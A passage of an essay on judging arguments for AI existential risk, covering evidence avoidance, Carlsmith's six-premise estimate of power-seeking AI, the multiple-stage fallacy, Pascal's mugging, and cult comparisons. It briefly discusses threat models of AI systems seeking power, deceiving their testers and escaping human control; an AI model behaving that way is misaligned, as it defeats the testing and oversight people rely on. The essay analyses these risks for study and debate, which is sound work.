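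The puzzle mostly disappears if the driver is 99 per cent sure, instead of certain, that her car is still there. If her colleague is 50 times as likely to make his report when the car is gone, her odds fall from 99:1 to 99:50, and she should be about 66 per cent sure that it is still there. She also has no reason to avoid him, because the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never makes a person's decisions worse on average, judged by that person's own probabilities.

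Good's result assumes that people respond to evidence correctly. Salow (2024), in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, makes the same assumption in his solution to the paradox, and says that avoiding evidence need not be dogmatic when that assumption fails. It failed in Alexander's experience with Velikovsky. Salow also describes someone who has read in one newspaper that Arsenal won last night. If a friend searches the other papers for one that disagrees and shows it to him, he may reasonably go on believing the first report, because a search like that will usually turn up a mistaken report.

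### Fantl's defence of a closed mind

Jeremy Fantl goes further than most philosophers in accepting Kripke's conclusion. For him, being open-minded towards an argument requires being willing to lose confidence if, after spending some time on it, you find every step compelling and can't find a flaw. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, argues that people sometimes should not be open-minded in this sense. Someone who knows that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy can still know it after meeting a conspiracy theory they can't refute. Fantl compares this to Zeno's arguments that nothing moves, which nobody believes even though few people can find a flaw in them.

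His most surprising claim is that ignorance of a subject can help a person keep what he does know about it. The reasoning is the same as in Alexander's likelihood ratio. An amateur should expect to meet wrong arguments that look flawless to him, so meeting one is only weak evidence against his view. An expert who can't find a flaw has more reason to doubt what he believes.

The reviewer of Fantl's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that if an amateur in climate science can't tell good arguments from bad ones, he can't trust the arguments that led him to his present view either. The reviewer thinks the amateur's real protection is knowing that most experts reject the counterargument. Otherwise, an expert and an amateur could start with the same knowledge and meet the same argument, and only the expert would lose that knowledge. Fantl allows that the amateur may lose it too if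 he learns that the expert was stumped.

Fantl's principle applies only to people who know that the conclusion is false, and he admits that they can't use it to find out whether they do. He compares it to the rule that an empty gun is safe to fire, which is true but dangerous to anyone who wrongly thinks the gun is empty. The woman at the door can plausibly claim to know that no UFO is coming, but a claim to know that no machine will ever escape human control is much harder to defend. Someone who merely thinks such an escape improbable can still use Alexander's reasoning, since it requires only a prior and a poor record of judging such arguments.

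### Graves's test

Matthew Graves answered Cegłowski in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and which works on the dangers of advanced AI. Graves proposed that an argument is useful if it is more likely to work when its conclusion is true than when it is false. He imagined one clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 and another who says that 2 + 2 = 5. Pointing out that the speaker is a clown works equally well against both, while pointing out that the claim implies 0 = 1 works only against the second.

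Graves therefore distrusted arguments from the outside view, because people can use them as easily against unusual claims that are correct as against false ones. He gave the example of Norman Borlaug, the plant breeder whose high-yield wheat is often credited with saving a billion lives. If Borlaug had predicted this, a sceptic could have given him the same reply as any crank, that almost nobody in history had done such a thing.

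The test is right for evidence but too strict for priors. A base rate applies equally to everyone in the class by design. The sceptic would have been right to start with a very low probability for Borlaug, but wrong to stop there when he could have looked at the wheat. Alexander's policy also passes the test, because it isn't an objection to any claim. It leaves the prior unchanged, so someone who follows it can't say that an argument for AI risk is probably wrong because it was persuasive.

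The best answer to learned helplessness is to check an argument in parts. A reader who can't judge a theory of the Bronze Age can still find out whether an inscription exists and says what the author claims. Suppose a true theory passes each check 95 per cent of the time and a false one passes half the time. Passing five independent checks then gives a likelihood ratio of about 25, which raises a prior of 0.1 per cent to about 2.4 per cent. The reader has to choose the checks herself, since an author will suggest the ones the theory passes.

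Graves offered Cegłowski something similar. He listed five propositions that he believed and said that if he stopped believing any of them, he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski's side. One was that there are strong economic incentives to build autonomous systems that pursue an assigned objective as hard as they can. Someone who knows about business can test that without a view on superintelligence.

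### Who should distrust their own judgement

Alexander thinks that for 99 per cent of people, 99 per cent of the time, it is a mistake to act on arguments just because they can't answer them, since any politician, swindler or smooth-talking lover could then talk them into anything. He himself ignores arguments he can't answer only when they are of a notoriously deceptive kind and in fields he knows little about. He approves of doctors who ignore exciting new studies until reviewers have evaluated them, since by some estimates most medical studies are wrong. He also suggests that engineers are common among terrorists partly because a clever engineer may never have learned to distrust convincing arguments.

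He is glad that some people never learn helplessness, because only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. This suggests separating what people believe from what they investigate. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 3 is a poor reason to join a movement, but may be a good reason to spend an afternoon checking. The woman at the door could ring an astronomer. She could also wait two years to see whether the UFO comes, and would lose little by waiting if the visitors are wrong. Graves replies that with AI, people may not get to learn from a failed experiment. He argues that always missing the first case of anything is acceptable when failed experiments do little harm, but a fatal flaw when they do a lot.

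The policy suits a question best when the listener can't check the steps, has found contradictory answers equally convincing, and can rely on specialists with a good record. Ancient history meets all three conditions for Alexander. With the case for AI risk, many people can check some of the steps but not others, and they disagree about which specialists to trust. The policy also protects whatever a person happened to believe first. As Alexander points out, people who grow up in certain circles find it weird to hear that astrology doesn't work.

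## Long chains of premises, tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Cegłowski distrusted the form of the argument for AI risk as well as the people who made it. In his Idle Words talk, he called it "string theory for computer programmers" because its proponents reason from first principles about something nobody could test with the technology of 2016. He did not want a culture run by people who feel sure of conclusions from "a long chain of abstract reasoning", and he complained that they multiply enormous numbers by tiny probabilities. Both complaints also apply to arguments about other subjects, and simple arithmetic helps show when each is fair.

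### Multiplying premises

An argument that needs several premises is less probable than any one of them. For two premises, A and B:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The probability that every premise in a chain is true is the product of each premise's probability given that all the earlier ones are true. Five premises at 80 per cent each give about a 33 per cent chance that all are true.

Extra detail makes a story more vivid, so people easily miss that it cannot make the story more likely. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in the year ahead. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be broken off. The second group gave a higher figure on average, although both events can happen only if relations are broken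 off.

A long argument can be reliable if each step is nearly certain. A mathematical proof with a hundred steps is about 99 per cent reliable if each step is 99.99 per cent reliable. The steps in an argument about future machines are much weaker and hard to check by experiment. In MIRI's reply to Cegłowski, Graves conceded that this is "a huge problem". He said MIRI tries to state its ideas precisely enough for others to disprove them.

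### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that a certain kind of AI system will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He assigned a probability to each step in the argument. The systems he considered make plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion.

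| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
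| They go on to disempower nearly all humans permanently | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40 per cent partly because he expected tests to reveal many dangerous systems before anyone used them, unless the systems deceived their testers. On the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of humans losing control everywhere.

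He asked readers not to put too much weight on the numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his best guess moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. Multiplying six probabilities can easily produce a range this wide, since raising each one from 46 to 86 per cent raises the product from about 1 to about 40 per cent.

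In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Modest increases in the probabilities of the premises are enough to produce that change. For example, with invented probabilities of 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 per cent for the first five premises and the others unchanged, the total would be 10.4 per cent.

One such revision does not show that the first estimate was careless. Carlsmith later pointed out that people should see at most a 50 per cent chance that their probability for a claim will double, and at most a 10 per cent chance that it will grow tenfold. Anyone who thinks either increase is more likely than that should raise their probability now. He also regards it as a warning sign when people who think catastrophe is unlikely keep getting more worried.

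### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave each a 50 per cent chance. Yudkowsky revisited the forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* after Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74 per cent, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

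Yudkowsky thinks that people who estimate in stages tend to make three mistakes:

1. They don't properly assume that the earlier stages have happened. A candidate who has already survived four stages is probably much stronger than he looked at the start.
2. They overlook other routes to the same outcome, so they treat optional stages as necessary.
3. They prefer middling probabilities, so listing more stages drives the total towards zero. A sceptic who wants a low answer has a motive to list more.

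An invented example shows how much the first mistake can matter. Suppose there was an even chance that Trump had lasting support among voters. He would have a 90 per cent chance of passing each stage with that support and a 10 per cent chance without it. Before the race, his chance of passing any single stage is 50 per cent, as Silver said. But his chance of passing all six is 27 per cent, while Silver's method gives 1.6 per cent. After four successes he almost certainly has the support, and his chance of passing the last two is 81 per cent.

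Carlsmith discussed these criticisms in his report. He deliberately made his probabilities conditional, and he called the total a lower bound because AI could cause a catastrophe by other routes. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two.

It is harder to tell whether he imagined the earlier premises vividly enough when he set the later probabilities. Someone who now takes his first two premises as settled would get about 10 per cent from his probabilities for the other four. If that seems far too low to them, and they have learned nothing else relevant, they would have set the later probabilities higher than he did.

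### How the choice of stages changes the answer

The multiplication rule is correct, and several readers objected to calling its use a fallacy. One said the name lets people dismiss an estimate without finding a specific error. Another, who had taken part in a forecasting tournament called the Good Judgment Project, remembered that its best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. This partly supports the method, though those forecasters answered short-range questions and soon learned how accurate they had been.

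Yudkowsky's worst example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate, in about 30 stages, of how likely cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) was to work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) agreed that people can misuse the method. But after earlier discussion, he had already made a new model that dropped the stages that were very likely to succeed and most of the allowance for unlisted problems.

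Dropping near-certain stages is sensible because small errors in them compound. For example, a forecaster who has read about overconfidence might never give a stage more than a 90 per cent chance, even if every stage really has a 98 per cent chance.

| Number of stages | True chance of passing them all | Forecaster's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 59% |
| 10 | 82% | 35% |
| 20 | 67% | 12% |

The forecaster looks modest at every stage, yet ends up far too confident that the event won't happen.

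Carlsmith tested his own estimate by reducing the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and the product was again about 5 per cent. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since he had grown used to the original six premises and was trying to keep his numbers consistent.

The estimated risk can change far more if survival, rather than catastrophe, requires every step to succeed. Suppose survival requires that researchers find a way to make AI safe, all the leading companies adopt it, nobody else builds a dangerous system, and governments respond in time. If each step has a 60 per cent chance, humanity has a 13 per cent chance of surviving, so the risk is 87 per cent. One reviewer of Carlsmith's report, who preferred to treat survival this way, put the risk above 77 per cent.

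The two approaches disagree about whether one success is enough to prevent a catastrophe or one failure is enough to cause it. The answer depends on facts such as how much damage a single careless developer could do and whether other people could stop it, so counting premises can't settle the disagreement.

Others replace each single probability with a wide range. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, gets a best estimate of about 1.6 per cent and argues that averages mislead when the ranges are so wide. On his figures, the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 per cent. But the decision whether to take precautions depends on the average. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 20 per cent, the overall chance of catastrophe is about 10 per cent.

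### Pascal's mugging

Cegłowski's complaint about enormous numbers concerns expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal used this kind of reasoning to argue that people should believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because heaven is infinitely good. The usual reply is that some other god might punish that belief, so the infinite rewards cancel out.

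*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) replaces the infinite stakes of Pascal's wager with finite ones. A stranger threatens to use magic powers to kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is given five dollars. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

Yudkowsky was worried about a formal version of Occam's razor, in which each extra binary digit in a hypothesis's shortest description halves its prior probability. A few extra symbols can make the number of threatened victims incomprehensibly large, so the stakes grow faster than the probability shrinks. An AI that followed the rule might let such threats override everything else. Yudkowsky would rather have doubted his own grasp of rationality than pay, but he could not say what was wrong with the calculation.

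In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man would keep a promise to repay him tomorrow, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet. Pascal replies that such a large promise is much less credible, since he doubts the man has that much money.

The mugger then claims to have magic powers. He gets Pascal to say that there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that he will keep any promise, however extravagant. After Pascal has given this figure, the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for his wallet, which is worth one happy day. Pascal's expected gain is 100 days for the loss of one, so he hands over the wallet.

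Pascal's first reply was good, but he lost the argument when he agreed to a probability that stayed the same no matter how much the mugger promised.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought people go wrong by taking rough estimates literally. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he compared a restaurant that averages 5 stars over three reviews with one that averages 4.75 over 200. Most people would rightly trust the second rating more. A beer-rating website he cites corrects for small samples by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66, much as Laplace added imaginary trials. That formula gives the first restaurant 3.97 and the second 4.70.

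Such a correction is necessary even if the estimates are unbiased, because the highest one tends to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with options that are all worth zero. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of three options seems worth 0.85 on average, and the best-looking of 100 about 2.5.

For a charity, Karnofsky started with a bell-shaped (normal) prior for how much good an action does, and assumed that the estimate has a normal error too. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. If the prior has mean m and standard deviation s, and the estimate is x with an error of standard deviation e, then:

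adjusted value = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

This is an average of the prior and the estimate, weighted toward the more precise one. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and somebody estimates that an action is worth 10.

| Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 8 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 10% | 1 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 |

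A mugger's claim belongs at the bottom of this table. If he claims a value of X and the truth could easily be 0 or 2X, the error is about as large as X. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1), or just under 1/X, so his offer is worth less as he promises more. Assuming a fixed 99.99 per cent chance that he is lying doesn't protect anyone, because he can offset this by promising 10,000 times as much.

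Toby Ord replied under the post that he agreed with adjusting estimates, but that a normal prior was wrong for cases like the mugger's. The shape of the prior matters a great deal. Under a different prior, one action in a million is worth 1,000 and the rest are worth nothing, which also gives a standard deviation of 1. The mugger's word fits a value of 0 nearly as well as a value of 1,000, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. His offer is then worth about 0.0016, almost as little as under Karnofsky's formula.

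With good evidence, at a likelihood ratio of 100,000, the action would have a 9 per cent chance of being worth 1,000, and its expected value would be 91. Under the normal prior, a value of 1,000 starts with a probability of around 1 in 10^217,000, so the same evidence would make no practical difference. The normal prior defeats the mugger by ruling out enormous values in advance, so it would also rule out an enormous value that was real.

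*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to Karnofsky, objected to priors as extreme as this. Karnofsky answered that his prior was about how much better one action is than another and did not make any particular event nearly impossible. He also agreed with the paper's title, since he meant to reject only charities that rely on the size of the stakes and have no strong argument that they can make a difference.

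He did not think anyone could calculate the right prior for a charity, because the calculation requires a reference class and people disagree about which one to use. He preferred to state his intuition openly and let others challenge it.

### Percentages and billionths

The mugger's claim has a probability of one in quadrillions, whereas people who worry about AI mostly discuss risks measured in percentage points. Carlsmith's estimate rose from 5 per cent to more than 10 per cent, and even Bates, who argues that the risk is low, puts it at 1.6 per cent. People take dangers that probable seriously even when the stakes are not enormous, and homeowners insure against fires that are much less probable.

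A critic can reply that a donor should ask how much a donation reduces the risk of a catastrophe, not how large the risk is, and that the reduction may be very small. The journalist Dylan Matthews made this point in 2015 against people who multiplied a small reduction in risk by 10^54 future lives. If a charity cuts the risk by 1 in 10^17, it saves 10^37 lives on average, but if it cuts the risk by 1 in 10^60, it saves practically none. Scott Alexander, on Slate Star Codex, agreed that nobody can tell such small probabilities apart, but said that the AI risk movement doesn't depend on the argument Matthews criticized or use it very often.

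Some people did argue from tiny probabilities and enormous stakes. GiveWell reported in 2011 that it had met "numerous people" who thought that charities working against extinction must be the best if they had any imaginable chance of success. Cegłowski quoted Bostrom's book, which compares the happiness at stake to enough tears of joy to fill the oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. Yudkowsky, however, told people who worry about extinction not to argue from tiny probabilities. He gave the good reason that people who argue this way no longer have to care what the probability really is.

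A small personal chance of making a difference is also unlike the mugger's offer. Votes collectively decide elections, and although a single vote rarely changes the result, anyone can estimate its chance of doing so from the size of the electorate and the closeness of the race. There is no comparable way to estimate the chance that the mugger will keep his promise. Work on AI risk resembles voting to the extent that there is evidence that the work as a whole reduces the danger.

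### People now alive and people to come

Pascal's mugging can also rest on claims that sound much less absurd than magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger points out that the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. With an average population of a billion, around ten quadrillion people could still be born. On those figures, a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction is worth 10,000 lives in expectation.

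Carlsmith's argument hardly relies on such numbers. His first five premises give a 5.4 per cent chance that AI permanently disempowers nearly everyone by 2070, and only the sixth concerns the value of humanity's long-term future. He chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers, or their children, could expect to live to see whether he was right. An estimate of lives lost would need another premise about how many people would be killed, because people can lose power without dying.

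Suppose AI might kill all of the about 8 billion people alive today, and $1 billion of safety research would reduce the chance of this by 0.1 percentage points. The 0.1 figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one.

| Effect of the research | Cost per life, counting people now alive | Cost per life, counting ten quadrillion future people |
|---|---|---|
| As supposed | $125 | 0.01 cents |
| 100 times smaller | $12,500 | 1 cent |
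| A million times smaller | $125 million | $100 |

For someone who counts only people now alive, whether to fund the research depends on which row is closest to the truth. In the first row the research is an outstanding bargain, in the second it is worse than the best health charities, which save a life for several thousand dollars, and in the third it is a waste of money. Karnofsky's adjustment is useful in this case because an overestimate by a factor of 100 reverses the decision. But someone who counts ten quadrillion future people would fund the research in every row.

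This insensitivity to evidence is the fair part of Cegłowski's complaint. He recalled that communist authorities had used the same promise of a wonderful future to excuse present poverty. An argument about people now alive does not require anyone to accept poverty now for the sake of the future, since the people to be protected include the poor.

The enormous numbers can also be challenged. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) argues that a high level of existential risk makes reducing that risk less valuable, across a range of assumptions. In a simple case, humanity faces a 20 per cent chance of extinction every century and survives four more centuries on average. Eliminating this century's risk raises the average to five, a gain of only one century. If the risk were 0.1 per cent per century, eliminating it for one century would also add one century, raising the average from 999 to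 1,000.

The gain is astronomical only if the danger is high now and later falls almost to zero. Some people expect it to fall once humanity has safely built superintelligence. That expectation is another premise in the chain, so it needs a probability too.

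## Comparisons with cults, religions and cranks

Long chains of premises and enormous numbers are faults in an argument, but Cegłowski also objected to how arguments for superintelligence affect the people who accept them. Late in his Idle Words talk, he asks what sort of person someone becomes by sincerely believing in superintelligence, and replies that "the answer is not pretty".

### Cegłowski's social case

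Cegłowski calls the belief a religion that committed atheists can join. They don't have to start with God, because they imagine building a machine that knows everything and can do anything. If the programmers do their work well, it will be benevolent, and otherwise it will be the Devil. Believers have to act at once because the fate of the world is at stake, and they need money. The machine could also make people immortal, and Cegłowski counts four ways:

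1. It invents medicine that keeps their bodies young forever.
2. It scans their brains, even dead or frozen ones, so that they can live in a computer.
3. It reconstructs the dead from recordings and from other people's memories of them.
4. If our world is already a simulation, whoever runs it may have kept backups and might agree to restore them.

He also complains about behaviour. He says enthusiasts give people credit for outlandish ideas, because holding them shows the courage to follow an argument all the way, and that rich men in the industry come to think they are Batman. He also says some rationalists call people they consider ineffective "non-player characters", after the background figures in video games.

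Cegłowski thought the most harmful effect was what he called "AI cosplay". Bostrom's book lists six things a machine would have to master to take over the world, including strategy, hacking and social manipulation. Cegłowski thought believers in Silicon Valley were working through the same list. His favourite example was Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and now runs OpenAI.

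### Three claims that people run together

A listener could take this as evidence that superintelligence is not dangerous, that people have bad reasons for believing it is, or that this belief harms them. These are separate claims, and different evidence is relevant to each.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The belief is false | What AI systems can do, and whether people can control them |
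| It spreads for reasons unrelated to its truth | Who accepts it, and whether they do so just as readily when the evidence is weak |
| It harms those who hold it | How believers fare compared with similar people who don't believe |

A warning can be correct even if people react to it irrationally or learn of it from fiction. A man whose doctor gives him a year to live may quit his job, neglect his children and join a sect even if the diagnosis is correct. Films and novels did much to spread the fear of nuclear war during the Cold War, when both sides did have nuclear missiles.

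The second claim does affect how much to trust believers. If people would accept an idea whether or not it was true, an outsider can learn nothing about its truth from how many accept it. The third claim has less bearing on whether the idea is true. Reckless people may also have been careless in checking their reasons, but that is only a reason to give their word less weight.

In MIRI's reply to Cegłowski, Graves mostly responded by treating such claims separately. Medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, he wrote, and one has to look at arguments and results to learn which can do it. He also thought nobody should decide how much to spend on nuclear security based on whether they liked the temperament of Leó Szilárd, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction. As for immortality and galactic empires, a person can think it important to control AI and also think that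 colonising the galaxy would waste resources.

He also disputed some of Cegłowski's factual claims. He thought that crazier ideas might win headlines but did not attract more researchers or funding, and he doubted that people who worry about AI manipulate others more than programmers in general do. Neither he nor Cegłowski offered any figures.

### When an argument screens off appearances

Graves agreed that people should lower their confidence in an idea that looks "weird or crankish". But he held that a good argument screens off such appearances, meaning that they add no information once a person knows the argument:

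P(claim given argument and appearance) = P(claim given argument)

Suppose a man in robes says that 391 is not a prime number. His robes are a reason to doubt him. But if he adds that 391 is 17 × 23, anyone can check the multiplication, and his clothes no longer matter. Graves applied the same reasoning to two people who both look like cranks. If one gives good arguments for expecting human-level AI within a century, and the other can't give any for expecting UFOs to land in Greenland, Graves no longer needs to pay much attention to how they look.

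The multiplication settles the matter because the listener checked it herself rather than merely finding it convincing. Appearances still help her judge whatever she can't check, including what the speaker has left out. If she has to take someone's word for how hard it is to stop AI systems from seeking power, it still matters whether that person is careful and admits mistakes.

Graves uses the Wright brothers as an example of an objection that fails. Many people had wrongly thought they could fly, and anyone who bet against the Wrights for that reason would have lost. But the same bet would have won against nearly every other would-be aviator. Unlike most of them, the Wrights had tested about 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and made hundreds of controlled glides by the end of 1902, a year before their first powered flight. Anyone who knew about the glides had good reason to set the base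 rate aside, as did anyone who had seen Borlaug's wheat.

### Counting the resemblances once

Someone without time to check an argument has to decide how much weight to give appearances. Graves found eleven outside-view objections in Cegłowski's talk. Suppose each describes a trait twice as common in movements with false beliefs as in movements with true ones. Each trait then halves the odds that the belief is true. If the traits were independent, all eleven together would divide the odds by 2,048.

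These traits are far from independent. People who think a catastrophe is near will feel urgency, ask for money, regard their own work as very important and lose interest in other problems. Astronomers who had found a large asteroid heading for Earth would do the same. Once a listener knows that a group expects a catastrophe, most of the other traits are unsurprising and should hardly change her mind. The table shows how much this matters for someone who starts at 10 per cent, if each independent cause halves the odds once.

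| What lies behind the eleven traits | Combined likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven independent causes | 1/2,048 | 0.005% |
| Three independent causes | 1/8 | 1.4% |
| One cause | 1/2 | 5.3% |

The halving is an invented figure, but the first and last rows differ by a factor of about 1,000 only because the first row counts one fact as eleven separate facts.

Resemblance to a cult justifies only one update. A person who has lowered her odds because the believers are zealous should not lower them again each time she meets another zealous believer, because the meetings are not independent evidence. If she took her prior from taw's class of beliefs in a coming new world, with its supposed record of total failure, that prior already includes the likeness to religion. Further updates require new information, such as proof that the group's leaders made up their data.

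A fair comparison between a group and cults also counts the traits the group lacks. The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking guesses that people associate five to ten attributes with cults, and start to find a group "cult-y" when it has three or four of them. Suppose there are ten such traits, each found in 80 per cent of cults and 30 per cent of other groups (invented figures). A group with four of the traits lacks the other six, which gives a likelihood ratio of (8/3)⁴ × (2/7)⁶, or about 1/36. On these numbers, having four of the ten traits is evidence that a group is *not* a cult, but a critic who lists only the matches will conclude the opposite. The calculation treats the traits as independent, which they are not, so the true ratio is probably nearer 1.

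### The crackpot index

The mathematical physicist John Baez drew up the crackpot index in the 1990s, a well-known joke system for scoring the crank traits of people who claim to have revolutionised physics. It gives 5 points for each word in capital letters, 10 for opening with how long one has worked on the theory, and 40 for comparing oneself to Galileo. The largest penalty, 50 points, is for claiming a revolutionary theory but giving no concrete testable predictions.

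Some of these items concern manners, such as writing in capital letters or comparing oneself to Galileo, and others concern content. The items about manners help a professor who has received a hundred unsolicited theories and has time to read two. Once she has read a theory, they matter much less, and a lack of predictions matters more. People who know the list can also avoid the bad manners on it, so a low score is weaker evidence of a good theory than a high score is of a bad one.

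People who warned about superintelligence in 2016 would have lost few points for how they behaved. The 50-point item was a serious problem for them, as Graves recognised when he conceded that their predictions were hard to test. That objection is about the content of their claims, so they can't answer it by behaving respectably, but people can address it by testing AI systems as they improve.

### Apocalyptic AI

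Scholars of religion compared AI with apocalyptic belief before Cegłowski did, and more carefully. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing in popular books on robotics and AI: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of humans into purified bodies fit to live there. In books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, people suffer because their bodies learn slowly and die early. They escape by uploading their minds into machines and live forever in a virtual world.

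Robert Geraci studies how such ideas influence the public and governments, which he says matters whether or not the predictions are accurate. His work therefore bears on why the belief spreads. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) compares the West with Japan, where people welcomed robots for reasons closer to Shinto and Buddhism. Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots, and one Japanese roboticist wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. Geraci's explanation that Christian tradition makes the singularity appealing to Westerners is testable, because it implies that the idea should have less appeal in places without that tradition.

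Other parts of the comparison are looser. Geraci admits that nobody could have predicted from ancient Christianity that people would want to upload their minds, and it is much easier to find parallels afterwards. A Social Science Research Council essay on apocalyptic stories describes a stage of sudden rescue, such as scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. A real rescue of this kind would also fit the pattern, so a story's fit with the pattern is weak evidence of whether it is true.

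Moravec and Kurzweil promised salvation, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky warned that a superintelligence would probably destroy humanity unless people were very careful. Wishful thinking explains the promise better than it explains the warning. Cegłowski could answer that religions preach hell as well as heaven, but then his comparison with religion would fit almost any forecast of a very good or very bad future.

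The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue in a 2024 paper that the drive to build AGI has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. The paper is about what they call the TESCREAL bundle, a set of ideologies that includes transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. They hold that racism and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement. They also say that it builds systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and that talk of "safety" helps it evade accountability.

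These charges about motives and harm are serious, but an idea's ancestry is poor evidence about whether a technology is dangerous. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who founded much of modern statistics, were both eugenicists, and researchers rightly still use their methods to test medicines. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks that people can make safe, rather than a machine meant to know everything, and many people who fear superintelligence want much the same.

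### What happens when a prophecy fails

If believers would keep warning of disaster whatever happened, their persistence would be no evidence of danger. The classic work suggesting that believers behave this way is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, who studied a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. She announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group by posing as believers. They reported that the group mostly avoided publicity until the date passed, then decided that its goodness had persuaded God to call off the flood, and eagerly began spreading the news. The book helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict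 with each other or with what they see.

After Festinger's archive became available, Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used it to argue that nearly all of this was false. Martin's followers had recruited energetically before December. They issued press releases, published her messages in UFO magazines, planned a book and told a group of visiting boys that only 144,000 people would be saved. The group dissolved soon after the date passed. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected saucers to pick her up physically. She later won new followers, who compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, but these volumes neither describe nor defend the flood prophecy.

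The researchers' own notes also show how much they interfered. Martin's group revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". When no saucer came, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, then returned and said his doubts were gone. Martin brightened up and began to write the message that God had cancelled the flood. Another observer faked messages from aliens.

Thomas Kelly also found a double standard in the published book. It places a cemetery-plot salesman, who heard Martin's doctrine for over an hour in early December, in a period of little recruitment. It presents an Air Force sergeant, who heard the doctrine for an hour and a half on 18 December, as an example of vigorous recruitment.

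Some scholars think Kelly goes too far. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas objects that Martin and her closest followers became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed, and that a flawed study damages the theory of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly supposes. His objection is consistent with much of what Kelly found, because the leaders dropped the dated prophecy but kept their general belief in aliens. AlterNet's *How a key psychological concept was undermined once 'UFOs failed to arrive'* quotes Poulomi Saha, a Berkeley scholar who accuses Kelly of cherry-picking evidence.

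Other cases support Kelly on the main point. Studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses did not find the surge in recruitment that Festinger's theory predicted, and some found that the failed prophecy hurt recruitment. *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2025) argues that most groups die after a failed prophecy, and that scholars missed this because surviving groups are easier to study. For almost 70 years, people treated one vivid case, which its observers had partly staged, as a base rate.

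If Kelly is right, a movement that survives a clear failure is more unusual than Festinger's readers supposed. Martin's prophecy could fail clearly because it had a date. The claim that superintelligence will be dangerous whenever it arrives can't fail in the same way, so a person's continued belief in it shows very little.

### Rationalist groups that went wrong

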